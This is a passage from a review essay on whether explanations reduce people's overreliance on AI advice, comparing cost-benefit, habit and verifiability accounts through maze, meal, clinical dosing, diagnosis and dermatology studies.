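In the studies so far, workers earned $4 for about 20 minutes, however many mazes they got right. Many of them rejected wrong suggestions anyway, so something other than pay must have motivated them. Some said they enjoyed the mazes.

The fourth study added a bonus for each correct answer, which was 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Its 114 participants did hard mazes, and half of them saw lines. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents (interval 1.5 to 4.3), which supports prediction 3.

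The bonus made people more careful, but this doesn't show that they used the explanations more, because the analysis pooled people who saw a line with people who didn't. Those without a line could respond to the bonus only by working harder on the maze. The line also made much more difference than the bonus. People without a line had about 12 times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

A larger reward can also have the opposite effect. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in cartoon creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus, with 75 percent accuracy required to keep all of it. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but needed 90 percent accuracy to keep the full bonus. The high-stakes group took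 longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, people in the low-stakes group were more likely to keep their answer the longer they thought, but the high-stakes group did not show this pattern.

Johnson's results may differ from the maze study's because his participants had no sure way to check the AI. In the maze study, a line through a wall showed for certain that the AI was wrong, so a careful person would catch the error. Johnson's participants got no explanation and could only compare the AI's reading of the picture with their own uncertain one. He suggests that pressure may have led them to defer to the AI or share responsibility with it. His study was small, and the bonus depended on the total score instead of each decision. Still, like his participants, a doctor judging a sepsis dose often has no simple way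 to tell whether the AI is right.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, studied a simpler choice between accepting a suggestion and working alone. They show that a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

where the reward is for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose she would be right 80 percent of the time alone, earns 6 pence for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. If the effort of working alone feels like a loss of 0.6 pence, she'll accept the AI's answer even when it has only a 70 percent chance of being right.

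The researchers then had 180 people identify objects in distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 pence more if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 6 pence more if they had worked it out themselves when the AI's confidence was low. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results, while the flat bonus led people to pursue the money at the expense of good decisions. People responded to what each option paid, but the AI showed only its confidence and no explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether incentives make people read explanations.

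### What people would give up for an explanation

The fifth study tested predictions 4 and 5 with effort discounting, the method Westbrook and colleagues had used to measure how much reward people would give up to avoid mental effort. After practising with the AI, 76 people made a series of five choices. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The offer for the explanation option started at 50 credits and was meant to fall when they chose that option and rise when they turned it down. The credits they were willing to give up measured how much they valued the explanation.

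Half of the participants compared lines in easy and medium mazes. They gave up about 27 credits for a line in a medium maze and 10 for one in an easy maze (interval for the difference 5 to 29). The other half compared lines to written directions in medium mazes. They gave up about 25 credits for a line and 7 for written directions (interval for the difference about 10 to 28). Both results fit the predictions.

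In medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, but in easy ones they were worth only 5. If anything, this difference should have weakened the finding, because someone who valued a line at 1 cent in both mazes would give up 10 credits in the medium maze and 20 in the easy one. Instead, people gave up more credits in medium mazes, worth about 2.7 cents per line, compared with about 0.5 cents in easy ones.

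A bigger puzzle is that the printed formula for adjusting the offer doesn't match the procedure Vasconcelos and colleagues describe. They compare it to a binary search, which halves the remaining range after every choice, so someone who always took the explanation should see offers of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. Under the printed formula, she would see 50, 25, 37.5 and 31.25, because each time she takes the explanation, the new offer is the average of the last two. After five choices the offer would be about 33 credits, so she would appear to value the explanation at 67 credits even if she would have given up nearly all 100.

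If the software used that formula, it understated the value of explanations, especially for the people who valued them most. That would more likely shrink the differences between groups than create them. The formula may instead be a misprint, and the appendices don't give the rule the software used.

People seem to have paid for a line mostly to save time or effort, which fits the cost-benefit view. Only correct answers earned credits, so people might also have paid to improve their chance of earning them. This probably explains little of the 25 credits, because by the estimates in the table, a line prevented roughly one accepted error in every 50 medium mazes. People presumably meant to use the lines they paid for, so this study comes closest to measuring engagement.

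### Did people weigh effort against benefit?

The other four studies measured which suggestions people accepted, but this doesn't show who looked at the explanations. Participants answered a questionnaire about how they had used the AI, but the main analyses don't include their answers.

The lines may have worked for a simpler reason. Someone who accepts suggestions out of habit might still notice a line going through a wall. Overreliance would then fall because the errors were easy to see, without anyone deciding that checking was worth the effort.

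*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss people incur by relying on an AI too much and the loss they incur because they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. It applies this distinction to an earlier experiment in which explanations hadn't helped, a result the researchers had blamed on overreliance. Participants lost little by relying on the AI too much, so better explanations might need to help them recognise its mistakes. The lines in the mazes did this, so it is hard to know how much of their effect came from reducing effort.

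The bonus study is harder to explain this way. The same people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more, even though the lines were no easier to see. In the credit study, the amount people gave up also depended on how much work an explanation saved. These two studies are better evidence that people weigh costs against benefits than the larger studies of maze difficulty, although the sums were tiny.

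### Results beyond mazes

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers stopped both studies early because none of the effects they predicted was close to statistical significance, and they didn't publish the numbers.

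The researchers think five paragraphs were still too easy. In one study, at least 7 of the 17 people who had the hard version without highlights wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text, and in the other, at least 17 of 57 did. The researchers had also first expected explanations to add effort to easy tasks, and later revised that theory. They deserve credit for disclosing all this, and skimming is a plausible reason for the failure. But doctors read a lot of text and skim much of it, so the abandoned studies may be closer to clinical work than the mazes are.

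Few researchers have followed up the maze studies directly, and no independent team appears to have repeated them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* comes close to doing so. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI gave no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. The researchers conclude that partial explanations can be valuable where reducing overreliance is critical, as in medical diagnosis. However, a diagnosis is far harder to check than a route or a spelling.

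Explanations that are harder to check have done worse. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the opposite of prediction 1. A list of features doesn't show whether an answer is right, so a person may need a rough idea of the answer before the list can help.

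In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024), 34 people identified objects in noisy photographs while scalp electrodes measured their mental workload. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, as in the mazes, but it explained its answers with heat maps. People relied on it too much when the workload was high, and the heat maps made no significant difference at high or low workload. Participants had only six seconds to respond to each suggestion, which left little time to study a heat map.

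The researchers in the electrode study distinguish two reasons why a decision can be hard. A large maze takes more effort, but it has one answer that anyone can confirm. A noisy photograph may have several plausible answers, and more effort won't necessarily settle which is right. The researchers think medical diagnosis is usually more like the photograph. If so, the maze results apply most to clinical tasks that take a long time but have answers that are easy to confirm, such as finding an allergy in a patient's notes.

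Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their explanations were perfect, the stakes were low, and the participants weren't experts. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that their theory can explain why explanations sometimes fail, but argues that the theory's limitations prevent it from generalising to explainable AI in practice.

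Making explanations quicker to check might also not be enough for people who work in teams. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated workers who learn from one another whether to check an AI. The effort of checking was one of the strongest influences on overreliance in the riskiest conditions, but making checking easier didn't reduce the harm from overreliance. When workers could easily see their colleagues checking, nearly all of them checked. The simulation used no human data, so this is only a hypothesis about real workers. The maze studies couldn't test it because every participant worked alone.

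## The view that habit and bias decide, not calculation

The workers in the maze study used their AI for about 20 minutes, whereas a doctor who has spent a year on an intensive care unit may have seen a thousand dose suggestions from one system. On the rival view, she no longer decides whether to check each suggestion. She applies a general rule, perhaps that the system's fluid advice is good and its vasopressor doses tend to be too high, without reading the explanation. Some of the intensive-care clinicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues observed in 2023 behaved like this, ignoring the system throughout or taking the same part of its advice every time.

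### Fast and slow thinking

This view draws on dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The theory divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and reliant on shortcuts, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. A doctor might use System 1 to recognise shingles at a glance and System 2 to adjust a dose for a patient with failing kidneys. Shortcuts usually work well, and much of an expert's skill consists of good ones, but they also lead experts into mistakes.

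Automation bias is a shortcut of this kind, since following a machine that is usually right saves the trouble of looking for evidence. A doctor makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The term "overreliance" covers only errors of commission. Explanations can't do much about errors of omission, because there is no suggestion to explain.

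Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos apply the theory to AI explanations in *To Trust or to Think*. They think people are unlikely to examine every explanation, because that takes effort and people dislike effort. Instead, people form general rules about how competent the AI is and when to follow it. Designers, however, usually assume that people will examine each explanation and use it to spot faulty reasoning.

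So effort matters on both views, but on this one a doctor saves herself the effort by not considering the explanation at all.

Medicine already used cognitive forcing to counter too much fast thinking. It interrupts a doctor at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that this improves diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does, and they built three versions of it for AI advice.

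### The meal experiment

The researchers showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. The workers chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75 percent of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and its four best replacements, with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each.

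Some workers saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of the three forcing devices:

- a button they had to click to see the suggestion and explanation,
- a requirement to give their own answer first, which they could then change,
- a 30-second wait while the screen said that the AI was processing the image.

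Each worker tried two designs, including in some cases one with no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter when people chose which ingredient to remove. When their choice of replacement was also counted, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which wasn't statistically significant.

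The best evidence for the habit view is how badly people did when they saw wrong advice immediately. Only 8 percent of their answers named the right ingredient, compared with about half of the answers to the same questions without the AI. The error should have been easy to find, because the AI had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, which was on the plate but missing from the AI's list. A defender of the cost-benefit view could reply that people had little to gain by checking, since they earned $2.50 however well they did, and only the best performer in each batch got a $3 bonus.

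Forcing also seems to have made people use good advice less. The paper doesn't report separate results for right suggestions, but if people did much better on wrong suggestions and no better overall, they must have done worse on right ones. The averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time when they saw good advice immediately, and 67 percent of the time with forcing. In 100 questions, forcing would gain nearly five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lose nearly four where it was right. These figures are rough, and the loss could be due to chance, but a hospital more concerned about dangerous doses than slightly worse ones might accept that loss.

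Buçinca and colleagues also report that people least liked the designs that helped them most. Their evidence is mainly correlations showing that people who rated a design lower tended to do better with it when the AI was wrong. The average rating for wanting to use the system was 3.78 out of 5 without forcing and 3.62 with it, which is not a significant difference, and the three devices didn't differ significantly from one another. People high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, showed the clearest dislike, rating forcing at 3.44 and immediate advice at 3.75. Yet when they saw wrong advice immediately, they accepted the AI's ingredient 77 percent of the time.

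The experiment doesn't show that forcing made people read explanations, because someone who has already given an answer may stick to it. In an online experiment described in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people were less likely to switch to the AI's choice the longer they had spent on their own first choice.

Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing devices failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

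### Explanations as a signal of competence

If people judge an AI by general impressions, an explanation could increase their trust even if they don't examine what the explanation says. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a board game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, but people who had them finished faster and often made more accurate decisions.

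This combination can occur when an AI is usually right, because anything that makes people accept its suggestions more readily will then improve their accuracy on average, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. But the same results could come from explanations that really helped people in some cases and misled them in others.

Doctors show a similar pattern. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a study comparing local explanations, which account for a single prediction, with global ones, which draw on how the system handles cases in general. When the AI was right, doctors' accuracy was 92.8 percent with local explanations and 85.3 percent with global ones. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6 percent with local explanations and 26.1 percent with global ones. One of the researchers said that doctors tended to trust the AI more quickly with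 local explanations, whether or not it was right.

Two recent experiments found no detectable difference in the effect of explanations between right and wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right suggestions that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), they made people more confident but no more accurate. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, but people who were examining the explanations should have become more willing to reject wrong advice.

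The form of an explanation can also affect how people judge an answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people became more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, and explained an AI's predictions through coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text, each giving the same kind of information. When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, the odds that they would switch were about 6.5 times as high with text as without an explanation, while highlighting made no significant difference. This comparison is limited because the researchers tested highlighting in an earlier round with a differently built AI. People with no experience of AI who read text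 switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, but these subgroups were small.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to chains of thought, the step-by-step text that some language models produce before an answer. It argues that this text looks like human reasoning, so people start to think the system can reason. That alone doesn't make them defer to it, since people don't defer to every human who can reason. They defer when they also believe the system knows more than they do, a belief that years of headlines about AI beating doctors have encouraged. They may then trust it with tasks nobody has tested it on, such as rare lung diseases when it has only been shown to work on pneumonia.

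The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no new data, and much of its evidence is about other kinds of explanation. In one study it cites, some participants deferred to explanations that contradicted medical facts, concluding that "the model must know something I don't", but that study predates the current generation of language models. Lack and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from general use of these models is largely anecdotal. They also cite work on skin diagnosis in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people.

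The claim that there is no evidence of explanations helping people reject wrong outputs goes too far. The lines in the maze studies helped people do this, although on a much simpler task than diagnosis, and even the written directions didn't increase overreliance.

### Partial explanations

A milder kind of forcing gives people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. In the route-finding and text-correction experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

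This result is hard to explain on the habit view. If people took a full explanation as a sign of competence and stopped thinking, they should have accepted more wrong answers with a full explanation than with a partial one. The result is easier to explain on the cost-benefit view, because a full explanation of a route leaves less to check.

De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that people in these experiments engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. De Jong considers this consistent with weighing effort against benefit. A dual-process theorist could equally say that people follow a simple rule, such as trusting the AI when they feel lost.

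### Does the cost-benefit view rule anything out?

Vasconcelos and colleagues say that forcing devices can be seen as changing how much effort a choice takes, because they make effort unavoidable. This reading is reasonable, but if every device that works counts as a change in effort, no experiment on forcing could count against the view that people weigh effort against benefit.

The cost-benefit view can be tested once its defenders say how each device changes the effort or time required. None of the three devices in the meal experiment makes the explanation quicker to read. Someone who has to answer first has already done the work, so accepting the AI's answer no longer saves her that effort. The 30-second wait has a similar effect if she has nothing else to do but look at the meal. The button takes only a click. The view therefore predicts that people will use their own answers more with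 the first two devices, and that the button will have very little effect. It also predicts that they will read the explanation more closely mainly when the AI's answer differs from their own.

On the habit view, an interruption works by breaking an automatic response, so even one that takes little effort could be enough. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three interruption designs they tested, which slightly favours this view. But they had fewer than 50 people per design on average, so they could easily have missed a difference.

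A better experiment would test interruption and cost separately. For some people, the word "Sure?" could flash beside the suggestion and disappear by itself, which interrupts them but takes no effort. Others could pay a small fee each time they accepted a suggestion, with no interruption. If the flash reduced overreliance and the fee didn't, it would be hard to argue that forcing works by changing the cost of accepting a suggestion.

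Findings about trust also fit both views. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who felt they relied more on an AI used the underlying evidence less, though the link explained only about 8 percent of the differences between them. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This could reflect a general attitude, but it also fits the reading-threshold formula, in which people have more to gain from checking when they think the AI is likely to be wrong. An impressive explanation could also lower the threshold by making the AI seem more accurate. Researchers could test between the two views by giving people reliable figures for the AI's accuracy. If a meaningless explanation still made them accept more suggestions, that would be hard to explain on the cost-benefit view.

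### Reading when the AI disagrees

Spillner and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether people decide case by case. They analysed 283 people who each judged 15 students, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 11 of them. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the AI's explanations, and 87 percent of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it.

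The researchers first took this to mean that people weren't trying. But people who spent under two seconds on their final decision were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who took more than 20 seconds. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read closely. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

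Some of that extra time probably went on rethinking the case, because disagreement slowed people down even without an explanation. But disagreement added about four times as many seconds when there was a text explanation, because cases with text took roughly four times as long and the proportional increase was about the same. That suggests people read more when the AI contradicted them.

This counts against the idea that people apply one level of trust to every suggestion. But they may still be following a rule, "look closer when it disagrees with me", rather than weighing each case. That rule would be sensible here. People's first choices were right 65.5 percent of the time, so if their mistakes were independent of the AI's, the AI would be right about 84 percent of the time when the two agreed and 59 percent when they disagreed. But people and the AI probably make mistakes on the same difficult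 cases, which makes agreement less reassuring. A doctor who used this rule would miss the errors she shares with the AI, and nothing on the screen would prompt her to look for them.

### Does reading respond to the stakes of one case?

Researchers need to change the stakes of a single case to tell whether people are weighing effort against benefit or following a rule. The bonus in the maze study changed only between halves of the session, so people could have adopted a new rule for each half. Comparing drugs wouldn't distinguish the two either, because a doctor may have learned to check every vasopressor dose.

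A better test would use the same drug and the same suggested dose for two patients, one of whom has a weak heart and would be harmed more by an error. Doctors would have to click to see the explanation, and it would have to help them catch errors, since otherwise higher stakes wouldn't make it worth reading. The system would also need to be equally accurate for both patients. If doctors opened the explanation more often for the patient with the weak heart, they would be responding to the stakes. If they opened it equally often for both, the simpler account would be that they were following a rule about the drug.

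A middle position is that doctors weigh effort against benefit while they are getting to know a system and then act from habit. Psychologists test for this kind of habit in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food worthless to it, for instance by letting it eat its fill. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit, even though it first learned to press for the food. A hospital could run a similar test by telling doctors about changes to a system and recording which explanations they open.

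| Change | Weighs each case | Weighed once, then habit | Habit without weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient has more to lose than others on the same drug | Reads more | No change | No change |
| New explanations expose many more errors | Reads more immediately | Reads more after a delay | No lasting change |

The middle position seems the most likely. It explains how people can respond to effort and reward in experiments and still skip explanations on a busy ward without thinking about it. It also allows for rules of thumb, such as reading more when the AI disagrees with the doctor. But a doctor who skips explanations out of habit might keep doing so even after the developer improves them.

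Researchers know little about how long such habits last. De Jong points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session, when people may still be working out how to use the system. De Jong also warns that forcing could become less effective as people learn to answer the prompts without thinking. Even if the prompts work for 15 minutes with online workers, a doctor who sees them 20 times a day could start clicking through them.

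## The view that most clinical explanations cannot be used to check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the reader check whether the suggestion is correct. They think most explanations don't help with this. If they are right, a doctor who read every explanation would accept about as many wrong doses as one who skipped them all, so it hardly matters whether doctors decide what to read by weighing effort against benefit or from habit.

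On this view, d in the reading-threshold formula, the chance that checking catches an error, is near zero. In the first example, the threshold reaches zero when d falls to 18 percent. Below that, the doctor loses more by rejecting correct doses than she gains by catching wrong ones, so it makes sense to skip the explanation. The view also implies that designers won't help by making an explanation quicker to read if it contains nothing to check.

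### A maze path and a heat map

Some problems in computer science take an extremely long time to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Fok and Weld give the example of colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require trying an enormous number of combinations, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. The lines in the maze studies were similarly easy to check.

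By contrast, a heat map over a lung could look the same whether the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia is right or the shadow is really fluid from a failing heart, because the model responds to the same shadow in both cases.

Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong". In their example, a film review praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. An AI wrongly classes the review as positive and highlights the praise. The explanation looks fine because the highlighted words really are praise, but it is useless for checking the classification. Highlighting does let readers check the answer to some other questions. For example, if someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, that sentence confirms the answer.

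An obviously wrong heat map can still expose an error. Fok and Weld mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung. That should worry any doctor, but the patient could still have cancer, since a model can be right for the wrong reason. Dismissing the diagnosis because of the map could mean rejecting a correct answer, but otherwise the doctor has to read the scan from scratch.

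Many researchers have tried to make explanations more faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the model reached its output. Fok and Weld think this is mostly irrelevant to a single decision, since an explanation can describe the model's reasoning perfectly even when the model's answer is wrong.

They also show how much verification could help. Suppose someone who is right 80 percent of the time works with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can accept those answers and solve the rest herself. She is then right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of cases, slightly more than she would be alone. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, the same calculation gives 96 percent. If she couldn't tell when this second AI was right, she would be right 80 percent of the time whether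 she followed it or ignored it.

In medicine, doctors often can't use an explanation to verify an answer with certainty, though they can sometimes see that a dose is dangerous. Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees and that an explanation can be useful without fully verifying the answer. For example, a path that showed only 90 percent of the route through a maze would still save a lot of work.

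Fok and Weld also object to the usual practice of counting every wrong suggestion that a person accepts as overreliance. If the AI is almost always right and the person is right 60 percent of the time, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, even though she will occasionally accept an error. They think researchers should ask whether she relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right. By that standard, a doctor who accepts a wrong dose after skipping an uninformative explanation may have done nothing wrong.

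### The evidence from earlier experiments

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks on which researchers had tested explanations. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did just as well on them when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

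The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The five successes involved mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia and multiple-choice questions. The only clinical study they included was on sepsis treatment, which has no agreed right answers to score people against. The theory therefore needed testing on clinicians.

### Where doctors look when a dose is unsafe

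If explanations help doctors reject unsafe doses, doctors should look at them more when a dose seems wrong. Nagendran and colleagues tested this with the 19 doctors in the London simulation whose eye-tracking worked. The screen showing the AI's advice drew an average of 962 fixations when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanation panels drew 94 when it was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few doctors.

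The researchers say the extra attention went almost entirely to the suggested dose and not to the explanations, but their figures make this less certain. If 94 and 75 are average fixations per panel, as they seem to be, the four explanation panels account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. Doctors may have looked at the explanations a quarter more often when the dose was unsafe, but the study was too small to tell.

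The experiment also has a flaw that matters more for Fok and Weld's argument. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the suggested dose was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who studied them closely would have learned little about whether to stop the dose. The study can show whether doctors turn to explanations when they are worried, but not whether good explanations would help them.

Doctors looked at each panel between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as would be expected by chance for its size. The panel of past cases had the highest ratio, perhaps because it had the most text. The doctors blinked about 24 times a minute when looking at the AI's advice and explanations, compared with 12 when looking at the patient, the monitor and the chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been looking at the AI's reasons without thinking very hard about them.

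Even so, doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses, presumably because they could tell from the number alone. The formula's d should therefore include only the errors that a doctor catches by reading the explanation, not absurd doses that she would have refused anyway.

In their report on the same experiment, Festor and colleagues found that doctors didn't go back to the chart or the monitor significantly more often after an unsafe suggestion either, but they did ask for a second opinion more often. A senior colleague may be a better check than any panel on a screen, because a colleague can examine the patient and answer questions. Doctors rarely gave way to a nurse, though. In one unsafe case per doctor, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose, and this made no difference 95 percent of the time. Two doctors who had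 meant to stop an unsafe dose gave in.

### Do explanations change what doctors prescribe?

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) was a larger study of the same kind of decision, without eye-tracking. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 sepsis cases on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose from the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the features that had most influenced it. The AI Clinician was trained on hospital records from 2001 to 2012.

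| | AI dose only | AI dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid, compared with no advice | 90 ml per hour | 85 ml per hour |
| Change in vasopressor, in micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Time per case | 79 seconds | 83 seconds |

The explanation made almost no difference. Doctors also took 83 seconds when they had no advice, and none of the differences in time was significant. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations 2.2 on average, and consultants rated it 2.0. Several commented that the listed features didn't make physiological sense.

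The averages could hide a useful effect of the list, even though doctors appear to have ignored it. A perfect explanation would make doctors follow good doses more closely and bad doses less closely, and the two changes could cancel out. The researchers had no correct doses to compare with, so they couldn't separate the two. The causes they suggested don't resolve this either. The AI's dose alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. The list may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Or doctors facing one tiring decision after another may have quickly adopted a rule about whether to use it, which would fit the habit view.

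### Catching errors when the diagnosis is known

Researchers can avoid this problem by using cases with a known diagnosis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each clinician saw nine written cases between April 2022 and January 2023. The AI's predictions came with explanations for 226 clinicians and without them for 231.

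Jabbour and colleagues made some of the models systematically biased. Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and image-based explanations than with no AI. They were 11.3 points less accurate with a biased model, and the study found that explanations did not reduce the harm.

This is the strongest evidence for Fok and Weld's view among clinicians, because the trial was large and tested whether explanations do what they are supposed to do. But its main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which can't show whether clinicians studied the images and found nothing that exposed the bias, as Fok and Weld's argument predicts, or hardly looked at them, as the habit view predicts.

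Smaller experiments have also found that explanations add little to the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with an AI's prediction, then with a map of the pixels that most affected the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 percent. If every surgeon read every scan each time, the maps added about seven correct readings out of 875, which isn't statistically significant. The surgeons also saw the maps last, so practice might explain the gain.

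In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants diagnosed sore throats with an AI's help. Some saw which features had contributed to its advice, some saw example cases, and some saw only figures on how well the AI performed. All three groups identified between 60 and 62 percent of the patients who had the infection. Participants identified 10 percent with a standard clinical scoring rule, which is the baseline for the improvement in the paper's title. On this measure, the performance figures were as useful as an explanation of each answer.

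### Explanations written by a language model

A fluent written explanation might be easier to check than a heat map, or it might only be easier to believe. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared the two kinds of explanation on lay people and doctors. An image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V had to explain them in text, even when they were wrong. GPT-4V is a 2023 model that accepts images and is several generations behind current ones.

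The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the patient had melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how much the AI's advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the prediction and its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
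| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. People still did best overall with text because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, text would give better results than a prediction alone for any AI that was right more than about 58 percent of the time. This is a reason to defer to an accurate AI, but the people in the study weren't checking the AI's answers. Even text that dermatologists had rated as poor persuaded them.

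In one case, the classifier called an abnormal but harmless mole a melanoma, and the accompanying text correctly described its two halves as mismatched. Abnormal moles are often uneven, so a reader could confirm the statement from the photograph and still accept the wrong diagnosis. This is a more convincing form of what Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong".

The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph without a list of options. The AI's advice raised the share of correct first answers by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely affected them. Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced doctors are resilient to the AI's errors. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training,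 while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

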